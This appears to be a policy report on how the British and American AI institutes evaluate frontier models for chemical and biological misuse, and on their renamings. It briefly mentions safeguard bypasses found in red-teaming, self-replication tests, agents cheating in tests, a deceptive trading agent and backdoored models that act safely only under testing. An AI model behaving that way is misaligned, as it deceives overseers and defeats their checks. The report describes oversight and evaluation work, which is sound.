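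Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* on 17 November that access had returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The first reports about Mythos 5.1 appeared on 9 September, so the gap for Anthropic's most restricted model was at least 32 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still has no legal power to demand a model, and that only legislation could change this. They want it to put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as helping to build a British industry of independent AI testers.

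The two institutes seem to have stayed on good terms. On the day of Narayan's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described the American institute as a partner. Some of the UK institute's biological research needs no company's permission. In October it published work on open-weight protein models, which it could examine regardless of what the White House decided.

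### One evaluation from request to report

In 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its deployment, and the tests included biology. The model is now far behind the most capable models, but the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes in unusual detail how the testers worked.

| Step | Documented | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Anthropic's cooperation was voluntary | Who proposed the test, and the terms for this model |
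| Preparation | The UK institute normally approves its methods and a draft report before it receives a model | The plan for this test |
| Access | Both institutes had a pre-release version for a limited period | The number of days, and whether the biology testers had a version without refusals |
| Trial run | Staff tried some practice tasks, read the results and adjusted their prompts and software | The exact adjustments |
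| Full biology test | The US institute used part of a public set of questions | Everything about the British test |
| Checking | Staff reviewed the results and corrected a few faulty tasks | The British biology scores |
| Report to Anthropic | Both institutes shared their findings before release | What Anthropic changed in response, if anything |
| Public report | The institutes published it on 19 November, four weeks after the release | The British biology findings |

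Staff wrote the plan and draft report in advance partly to save time, since a company may be about to release the model, and partly to protect against bias. Testers who have already chosen their method and decided how to present the results can't easily switch to a measure that makes the model look safer or more dangerous.

Before running the full set of tasks, the testers used a trial run on practice tasks to fix problems such as confusing instructions and broken software. These problems can make a model fail, and testers who missed them would record a lack of ability. US AISI and UK AISI still warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model, because the public would have much longer to experiment.

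For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. The institute tested the model alone and, on some questions, with software for working with DNA and protein sequences. LAB-Bench is public, so anyone can repeat the test, and it came with scores from experts with doctorates, which gave the institute a baseline.

The UK institute ran its own biology tests but said it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* repeats this without giving a reason. The findings may have been too sensitive to publish, or the institute may have wanted to protect questions it planned to reuse.

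The published American test needed little secret government expertise. The institute took its questions from a public source and did not launch TRAINS until the day after it published the report. If Dstl or the intelligence agencies contributed to the evaluation, they probably did so in the British half, which outsiders cannot check.

The institutes published another joint pre-deployment evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. The UK institute's list of its work shows no later joint report of this kind, though it includes a July 2026 joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that covered only cyber.

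## What the tests measure and what they have found

Multiple-choice questions, which the US institute used for biology in the 2024 joint tests, resemble a real attack less than any other test method. Tests are more realistic when specialists question a model at length, or when testers ask it to write laboratory instructions or watch people use it in a wet lab. These methods also cost more and cover fewer topics, so the best evidence usually concerns a single task and a model that is no longer among the most advanced.

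| Method | What testers score | Usual comparison | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Share of answers that are correct | Specialists' scores on the same questions | Whether anyone could use the answers in a laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | How far a model helps a specialist through a scenario or towards a goal | Earlier models | Whether a novice would ask the right questions or notice mistakes |
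| Written protocols | Whether laboratory instructions are accurate and complete | Specialists' protocols | Whether a novice could follow them |
| Human uplift studies in a wet lab | Share of people who complete practical work | People with web search only | Whether the result holds for dangerous materials, other people and newer models |
| Agents doing computational biology | Share of computer tasks a model completes by itself | Earlier models | Anything about physical work |

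Agents are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. They don't fit neatly into this order because they replace some of a biologist's work instead of helping a person do it.

### Question sets

The UK's AI Security Institute published its first detailed results in chemistry and biology in May 2024. According to its post *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, staff put more than 600 private questions to five publicly available models, which the post does not name. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some were phrased as a novice might ask them and included misconceptions that a model had to identify to answer properly. Others were phrased as an expert might ask them and covered niche topics. The models had to write their own answers, so they could not eliminate wrong options.

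The human specialists had doctorates or relevant work experience, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question. Most of the models did about as well as the specialists, though one gave incomplete answers more often and another was slightly weaker overall. Models also had particular gaps, such as sometimes inventing commands when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

This was much more informative than the 101 microbiology questions the Taskforce had presented at Bletchley Park, because readers could compare the models with people. But in three of the four areas, only two or three specialists answered each question, so one specialist's weakness in a subject could noticeably shift the baseline.

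Marking hundreds of written answers by hand is slow, so the institute used another model as the marker. Less than 1% of the time, this marker passed an answer that human markers had judged incorrect. It was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the humans, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of fully correct answers is therefore more trustworthy than the number of partly correct ones.

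In December 2024, the US institute tested OpenAI's o1, a newer model, on 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, and the results were less impressive. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 scored below specialists in four categories and about level with them in the fifth, reading tables from research papers. The models they compared with o1 included the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested that autumn. The UK institute again withheld its biology findings.

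Several choices by the testers affected o1's score:

- **Software.** The specialists had been able to use outside tools for questions about DNA and protein sequences, so the US institute gave the models similar tools. This brought o1 close to the specialists on sequence questions.
- **Repeated attempts.** On 33 questions about planning laboratory work with DNA, o1 matched the specialists when testers took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. With so few questions, each is worth 3 percentage points and the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so "matched" is a loose description.
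- **Question format.** The US institute rewrote some of the sequence questions, 200 in all, so that models had to supply the answer themselves. Scores generally fell.

The drop suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses among four options for the rest will score about 62%. But strict marking of the rewritten questions probably understated o1's ability, since many of its wrong answers were off by one. For example, it gave 380 for one length when the correct answer was 379.

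US AISI and UK AISI considered multiple-choice tests most useful when a model is clearly weaker than specialists. Once a model reaches specialists' level, testers need other evidence, and the institutes suggested practical laboratory studies. The US institute said it was still unsure what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US institute had stopped publishing its research, so its published results are unlikely to become much more informative soon.

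The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the fullest set of British results, drawn from tests of more than 30 systems over two years. It used two new private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with over 280 questions. Some of the questions were about troubleshooting failed experiments, and separate tests covered similar troubleshooting from photographs of laboratory work.

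| Test | Specialists' score | First model above the specialists | Best model by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 60% higher, or roughly 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | Third quarter of 2024 | Above the specialists |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% higher, or roughly 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above the specialists in two of the three |

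The best model scored about 61%, which is "60% higher" than the specialists' 38% in relative terms. The specialists' low scores show how hard the questions were, and a group of specialists in different fields would probably have done better than any one of them.

The troubleshooting results are more relevant to misuse than the general ones. A novice with a failed experiment and nobody to ask may give up, and until mid-2025 models were much worse than a doctoral student at explaining a photograph of the problem. But the tests used prepared questions, whereas a novice in a real laboratory may photograph the wrong thing, leave out the detail that matters, or not realise that anything has gone wrong.

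### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers can ask follow-up questions, which makes their work more like a real conversation than a fixed test. The AI Security Institute has described two approaches. In one, a specialist works through a scenario with defined steps and checks whether the model helps with each. In the other, the specialist starts with a broad goal and explores how much the model can help achieve it.

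The institute's red-teamers usually test each scenario once, while its automated tests normally repeat each task ten times. If a model gives a dangerous answer on 30% of attempts, a single attempt has a 70% chance of missing it, but the chance that ten attempts all miss it is less than 3%.

Specialists may also get more from a model than a novice would. A virologist will notice an error and ask about it, perhaps without counting this as their own contribution. The result is therefore useful for judging the risk from trained attackers but could overstate the risk from everyone else.

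Few of this method's findings about dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology are public. The Trends Report instead gives red-teaming results for safeguards. The institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although some newer systems took its specialists far more effort.

### Written protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is harder than answering a question because the instructions must be complete, in the right order and suited to the person who will follow them. The AI Security Institute asked models to write three protocols, in bacteriology, virology and chemistry, and scored them out of ten. A score below five meant that the protocol would fail because at least one essential part was missing.

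Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. As with the questions, other AI models did the marking, so the marker and the writer may share a blind spot. The institute partly addressed this by having the marks checked against wet-lab results, but only for selected protocols.

An average score can hide how reliable a model is. If five of its ten protocols score 9 and the other five score 1, the average is 5, just high enough to count as feasible. A specialist would discard the bad protocols, but a novice might not be able to tell which they were and could spend weeks following one that would never work.

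The institute also tested whether models help people without a scientific background write protocols. One group used frontier models and another used only the internet. On one hard virology task, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean that people were almost five times as likely to succeed with a model. Odds compare successes with failures, so if 20 people in 100 succeed, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives about 1.2, which corresponds to 54 successes in 100. The change in probability depends on how many people succeed without a model, and the institute did not give that figure with the result.

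| If this share succeeded with the internet alone | This share would succeed with a model | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 9% | 4.4 |
| 20% | about 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | about 82% | 1.6 |

The effect is substantial in any of these cases. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, a success rate of 20% would rise to about 41%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. It is less clear how much the participants learned, because someone could submit a protocol that the model had largely written and receive a high mark with little idea how to carry it out.

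### Human uplift studies in a wet lab

Laboratory studies address that problem directly because participants have to do the work. The results so far are mixed, and none settles how much a current model helps.

The UK institute reported in its December 2025 Trends Report that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model. It gave no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model, so the finding doesn't show how much of their success was due to AI. The institute also found that participants who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, but participants were not randomly assigned to use it a lot or a little. The keenest participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder, and people who got further into the task would have had more to ask about.

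*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos, a US Energy Department national laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly gave five of them o1 and the internet, and gave the other five, the comparison group, the internet without AI. The task was to make common laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. It took about three days, and each stage depended on the one before.

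| First attempt | With o1 and the internet | With the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Completed day three, and so the whole task | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. This difference of 40 percentage points comes from only two extra successes. If o1 had made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore said the result was consistent with uplift but the study was too small to establish it.

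The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of another question to o1. This let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but a novice working alone would not have had that help, so the success rates in both groups may be too high.

The most useful findings came from watching people work. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, participants found the extra features distracting and mostly went back to text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This error seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A test that scored only written answers could easily miss this slowdown, and might even give higher scores for the extra detail.

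Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to measure uplift well, since people without AI could mostly do it. They recommended tasks that few or none of the comparison group would complete. They also suggested dividing the work into sections and having every participant attempt all of them, even after failing one. In their study, only four people reached day three on the first attempt, so the study provided almost no evidence on whether o1 helped with that stage.

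More controversially, they argued that researchers should stop trying to achieve statistical significance in such studies. They thought people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that detailed observation would be more informative than a formal test. They are right that observation can explain why a model helps or fails, but a government also needs to know how large the effect is, and watching five people is not enough to measure it. In its January 2025 guidance, the US institute had taken the opposite view and advised researchers to recruit enough people to rule out a worrying effect.

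Another laboratory study, in 2025, found little gain for novices, a result that may not hold for newer models.

Laboratory studies are too slow and expensive to run on every new model, but the UK institute has explained how they can make cheaper tests more useful. For example, if novices gain nothing from a model that scores 50% on the institute's questions but gain a lot from one that scores 80%, staff could watch for scores approaching 80% and run a new study only when a model reaches that level. However, the relationship between scores and benefit to novices may change. A later model could score 60% and still help novices a great deal because it explains things more clearly or asks users better questions. In 2024 the institute called the reliability of such shortcuts an open scientific question.

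### Agents doing computational biology

Biologists do a good deal of work at a computer before they handle any materials. The UK institute tested models on part of this work by giving them web search and biology software and asking them to help design a plasmid.

In an easy version of the test, staff gave the model the database references for the genetic sequences it needed. By 2025 the best models retrieved the sequences every time. A harder version gave only general instructions, and the model had to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them. Models were improving at this but still made mistakes. They also struggled with the complete design, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order.

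Even so, the institute thought that AI might cut the time for this kind of design from weeks to days. Both findings can be true if the user is a specialist who can correct the order in an hour and no longer has to do the searching. A novice who couldn't see the error would gain much less, although the usual worry about uplift focuses on people with little training.

An agent may also need to choose between specialised tools, some of which are biological AI models. Lee, Worland and colleagues studied this for RAND, which is not a government body, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* Johns Hopkins had asked the US institute in 2025 for similar tests.

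None of these tests involves physical work. A model could produce a perfect design that nobody in the room was able to make.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Whether a model performs at "expert level" depends on the questions and on the experts, so two differing official findings from 2024 can both be true. The UK institute found early in the year that models outscored its biology specialists, while the US institute found in December that o1 trailed specialists in most categories. The British questions were mainly about knowledge and experimental design, and were hard enough that specialists got well under half of the marks. The US test, LAB-Bench, also covered skills such as reading graphs and handling long sequences, and its specialists had software for some of that work.

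Tests of written work and laboratory work can also produce different results without either being wrong, because a model may greatly improve a novice's protocol but do little for the novice's ability to handle equipment. The two early 2024 studies that found no significant difference, by RAND and OpenAI, tested only written plans and used models from 2023. The British study with a positive result also tested written work, but it used later models and a different task. Improvements in the models may explain the difference, though the choice of task could have contributed.

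Small samples cause a third kind of disagreement, which can arise even when two studies use the same model and the same task. Suppose that 10 of 40 people succeed with a model and 6 of 40 succeed without it. The success rates are 25% and 15%, a difference of 10 percentage points. The uncertainty follows from the standard formula for a difference between two proportions:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.089

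Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +27 points. The trial therefore can't show that the model helps, but it also can't rule out a very large effect.

Suppose a second team repeats the trial and gets 14 successes with the model and 6 without. The difference is 20 points, with an interval from about 2 to 38, so this team can report a statistically significant uplift. The two studies' intervals mostly overlap, and their results differ by only four people out of the 40 who used the model, though news reports would probably present them as contradictory. If the teams pooled their data, they would have 24 successes in 80 with the model and 12 in 80 without, a difference of 15 points with an interval from about 2 to 28.

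A team would need about 250 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 15% to 25%. Few laboratories could train and supervise 500 novices, which partly explains why Romero-Severson and colleagues gave up on statistical significance. Pooling results is better, but it works only if teams use the same task and similar models.

The difficulty of the task also affects whether a study detects uplift. A model can add little when nearly everyone in both groups succeeds, as partly happened at Los Alamos. If nearly everyone fails, a model may improve several steps of the work without changing how many people finish. A study that reports only completion would record no uplift in either case. Recording success at each step would make these improvements easier to see and would show whether a model had helped people get through the most difficult part.

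### The American draft guidance and the remaining difficulties

NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift (SP 2400-801) is meant to make this work more consistent. In its notice about the earlier draft on automated benchmarks (AI 800-2), NIST said that consistent practices for evaluating AI were "only beginning to emerge".

The new draft's title includes the phrase "SI-driven uplift", which uses the federal government's new term for AI. According to NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), SI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. If NIST interprets the term as broadly, the guidance could apply to specialised biological models as well as chatbots.

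*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews from the summer of 2025 with researchers who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which six were about biology and seven examined the worst that an attacker might do with a model. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If a trial with 110 participants is split into two equal groups with success rates of around 20%, the measured difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

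One interviewee complained that people often confuse how well users can perform a task with a model today with how well they would do so after several years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a decision about release depends partly on the second. If participants are poor at questioning a model, the trial may understate what the same model will later let people do.

Comparison groups are also becoming harder to maintain. AI is now part of many everyday tools, and a participant who is supposed to work without it can easily open a chatbot. If a model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's success rate will be 22% and the measured uplift will be 8 points instead of 10.

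Developers may update a model or its filters during a study, so that early and late participants use different versions. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one fixed version, but it may be out of date by the time they publish. Participants also usually know whether they have been given a model, and their expectations may lead them to try harder or give up sooner.

Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies, including shared libraries of tasks, agreed rules for comparison groups, and training to bring participants to a similar level of skill with AI. Shared tasks would do the most to make small studies comparable, and would let researchers pool the results. But a shared biology task has to be realistic enough to be informative while still being safe to circulate.

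Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn even from well-run studies. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to appear because of commercial or security concerns. If researchers are more likely to withhold alarming results, the published studies will make models look less helpful to attackers than they are. Researchers could reduce this problem without revealing the task by publishing the number of participants, the success rate in each group and the confidence interval.

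## From "safety" to "security": what the renamings changed

While researchers worked on these methods, the British and American governments renamed their institutes and rewrote their stated purposes. Britain moved from "safety" to "security", and the United States from "safety" to "standards and innovation" and then to "super intelligence". Chemistry and biology remained in the stated purposes each time. The treatment of bias changed much more, as did the American treatment of models that act outside human control.

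### What the governments meant by the two words

Neither government kept to the distinction engineers often make between "safety", meaning protection against accidents, and "security", meaning protection against people who intend harm. By that distinction, a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon is a security risk, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a safety risk.

In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the UK government used "safety" broadly, to cover help for attackers, biased output, manipulation of users and the ability to deceive human operators. "Security" was narrower and more technical, and mostly concerned whether outsiders could break a model's safeguards or steal the model. The institute's scope included both.

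By February 2025, British ministers used "security" mainly to mean protecting the country and its citizens. The term covered weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud, which few people would call a threat to the nation. Ministers still counted loss of control over AI as a security issue, arguing that the country was putting AI into infrastructure its security depends on.

American officials used "security" to mean both the security of AI systems and national security, but they still sometimes talked about safety. A week before he announced the new name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

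### Britain's announcement of February 2025

Kyle announced the British change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. Cyberattacks came next, followed by crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

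In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle supported this with the institute's findings on models' chemistry and biology scores and on weak safeguards. But the harms he described as already happening were mostly in cyber and crime, such as fraudsters using a deepfake video call to steal $25 million. He cited no chemical or biological attack involving AI, so weapons probably headed the list because of how bad an attack could be.

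Kyle also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. He said the staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". People with different politics do disagree about what is fair, but an institute can measure a difference without ruling on whether it is fair, as staff did in the career advice study shown at Bletchley. Chem-bio testing also involves a political judgement about how much help for an attacker is too much. The institute measures how much help a model gives, and other departments define the threshold. The government could have divided work on bias the same way.

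Kyle's exclusion of freedom of speech is harder to explain. The founding paper had not listed it among the areas for early tests, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute had no published plan to do.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes one of its tests. Staff wrote requests for help with crimes, reworded them into many variations, and gave them to several models. Another model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The test measures whether a model will help, and the institute planned to measure separately how much uplift that help gives.

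Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies.

### Whether the British work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he wrote in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

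This was not accurate for bias. At the institute's launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper also suggested tools for checking training data for bias. By February 2024, besides the career advice study, the AI Safety Institute had repeated an earlier experiment on stereotypes in AI-generated images, using newer models. It found that the newer models produced better images that still contained stereotypes.

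Kyle's claim describes the institute more accurately just before the renaming. In February 2024 the institute said it would expand its work on society, focusing particularly on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. In the AI Security Institute's list of posts, no title from the following year mentions bias. The subject had probably faded already, though not completely. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on topics including bias in AI systems for transport and emergency services.

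Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told Meyer that the change risked leaving many harms unaddressed and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle answered that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through work on the responsible adoption of AI. He did not say that either would test frontier models before release, so researchers studying bias under these programmes would lack the early access that made the government's institute unusual.

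Loss of control stayed on the agenda, although the press release did not mention it. Meyer's article, first published the evening before Kyle's Munich speech, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of "AI running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, but Kyle contradicted it in the speech, saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". He also wrote in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

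The institute's later work is closer to the speech than to the press release. By May 2025 it had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 outside projects on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended.

Some work on AI's effects on society also continued. The May 2025 agenda listed six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Later that year the institute published studies on whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people. In May 2026 The Star described the institute's finding that chatbots could change people's political opinions. The interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, but the institute's work still extended beyond weapons and hacking.

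Chemistry and biology are much less prominent in the institute's own descriptions than in Kyle's speech. The agenda describes work on cyber, crime and autonomous systems at length, but says in a footnote that it does not cover dual-use science. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives seven examples of research areas, none of them chemistry or biology. The institute has continued the work, publishing its fullest results ten months after the renaming and two posts on biological AI tools in October 2026. It probably advertises the work so little because the subject is sensitive.

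### The American statement of June 2025

The Trump administration at first planned to keep the word "safety". On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the renamed institute would have largely the same responsibilities as before, according to a draft press release. Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead.

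In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but also that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. It is also unclear which standards Lutnick thought had limited innovators, since the old institute's guidance was voluntary.

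The department gave the renamed institute six tasks. Several continued earlier work, including guidelines for developers, voluntary agreements, unclassified tests and coordination with other agencies. The tasks also reflected rivalry with other countries, as the institute was to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people use foreign ones, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.

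FedScoop wrote that the institute's primary role looked "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a commentary for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the institute would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety.

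The later evidence suggests that the testing continued but that the institute took on more work to promote American AI. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

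None of these mentions weapons. Yet two months later the institute announced new testing agreements with three companies and described their purpose as national security. NIST also reports that the institute has agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying. At the end of May 2026, NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which promotes AI guidelines and standards, also dropped "safety" from its name. According to The National (2026), NIST explained that the group had expanded its goals to include innovation and adoption.

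### "Demonstrable risks"

The Commerce Department told the institute to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it tests for threats to national security. The department did not define "demonstrable". It named only these three risks, though "such as" allows for others.

A demonstrable risk is presumably one backed by evidence, which could show that harm has already happened or only that a model has an ability someone could misuse. In June 2025, cyber risk met the stricter standard because hackers were already using AI, while biological risk met only the weaker one, through models' scores on written questions.

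The department left out some risks that were at least as demonstrable, including the biased career advice and the lying trading agent shown at Bletchley, so demonstrability alone cannot explain the list.

The restriction to national security explains most of the other omissions. It would exclude bias in career advice, for example. Nuclear and radiological risks are probably missing because Biden had assigned them to the Energy Department. But Biden's memorandum had treated harmful autonomous behaviour as a national security issue, and the Commerce Department did not explain why it dropped this from the list. Officials may have thought the danger too speculative. The memorandum remained formally in force for another year, so the institute officially still had a duty to test for such behaviour.

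A strict rule about demonstrable risks would also be hard to apply, because testers often have to test for a risk to find out whether it is real. If the British Taskforce had followed such a rule in 2023, it might not have started on biology, where concern then rested largely on forecasts.

The evidence on autonomous behaviour has become much stronger since June 2025, most clearly because of the incident during the UK institute's cyber testing. The US institute has begun to work on related problems. NIST recently published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and the institute's page on the NIST website now features research on agents that cheat in tests. Either the institute now considers such behaviour demonstrable, or it does not treat the three examples as a limit.

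### The Action Plan's tasks in biology

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, looked further ahead than the Commerce Department's statement. It warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*).

Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, goes through the provisions that affect biology. The plan gave the US institute four main tasks:

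- lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and with other expert agencies
- build such tests and keep them up to date, with help from security agencies and research institutions
- assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour
- host meetings at least twice a year at which federal agencies and researchers share what they have learned about evaluation

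The second task appears under the plan's heading on biosecurity. For the first task, Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the institute's partners would include agencies with expertise in cyber, CBRN and explosives. Those fields cover a wider range of dangers than the three examples in the June statement.

The plan's firmest measure on biology would require organisations that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on voluntary statements. The measure did not involve the institute, and under the plan companies would still decide for themselves whether to let the institute test the frontier models they released.

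Outside biosecurity groups had lobbied for the institute to keep its role. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the government that AI companies lacked expertise in virology and molecular biology, and that the institute could bring such experts together for them. Hopkins reports that one of the Johns Hopkins center's main recommendations for the plan was to give biosecurity priority at the institute. The groups presented the tests as a service to companies, which also suited an administration that wanted to help industry.

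Hopkins welcomed the result but wanted the institute to concentrate on risks as serious as a pandemic. The frontier companies were already running many expensive biological tests, and a small government body could not sustain that. Hopkins also renewed the center's call for work on specialised biological models, but thought very few of them needed the institute's tests. In its view, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, while some biological models could also make the worst possible attack more severe.

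The task on backdoors could also matter for biology. Hopkins warned that a hostile state might build a model that behaves safely during a biosecurity test but dangerously after release. In that case, a good test result would be reassuring only if testers had also looked for hidden behaviour.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* still included research on controlling AI. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among the plan's priorities.

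### Risk areas before and after

The table compares what each government said its institute would work on before and after it was renamed. The British entries come from the 2023 founding paper, the February 2025 announcements and the May 2025 research agenda. The American entries come from Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement.

| Risk area | Britain before | Britain after | US before | US after |
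|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or autonomous behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes | Not named | Only foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Excluded | "As appropriate" | Not named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Yes | Not named | Not named |
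| Backdoors in adversaries' AI | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes |

Leaving a subject unnamed restricts an institute less than excluding it. The US institute may study any risk to national security that it considers demonstrable, whereas Kyle explicitly ruled out a focus on bias. But an institute with few staff will usually start with the subjects its minister has named, so an omission can have a large effect.

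### From CAISI to CAISSI

The American renaming in autumn 2026 followed from Executive Order 14434, Trump's order on terminology, and had nothing to do with the institute's work. The order applies to all federal agencies except where the law requires the old term.

Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella still used the order's definition on 6 December.

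Agencies relabelled much of what they had already published. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, online since 2017, was updated within a day of the order. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer, now cites the order, which was issued more than two years after the explainer was published. The abbreviation of the institute's new name still contains "AI", but the letters now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

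The institute's stated mission is almost word for word what it was in June 2025. NIST lists the same six tasks in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI", and has kept "demonstrable risks" and the three examples. The only other difference is that "NIST staff" has replaced two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. That change probably predates the new name, because Hopkins used the same phrase in the guide to the Action Plan. The first documents under the new name include the draft guidance on uplift, a subject the institute had worked on since 2024.

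The main practical effect is confusion. Giella found several departments using both terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for the institute's research now has to try both terms and three names.

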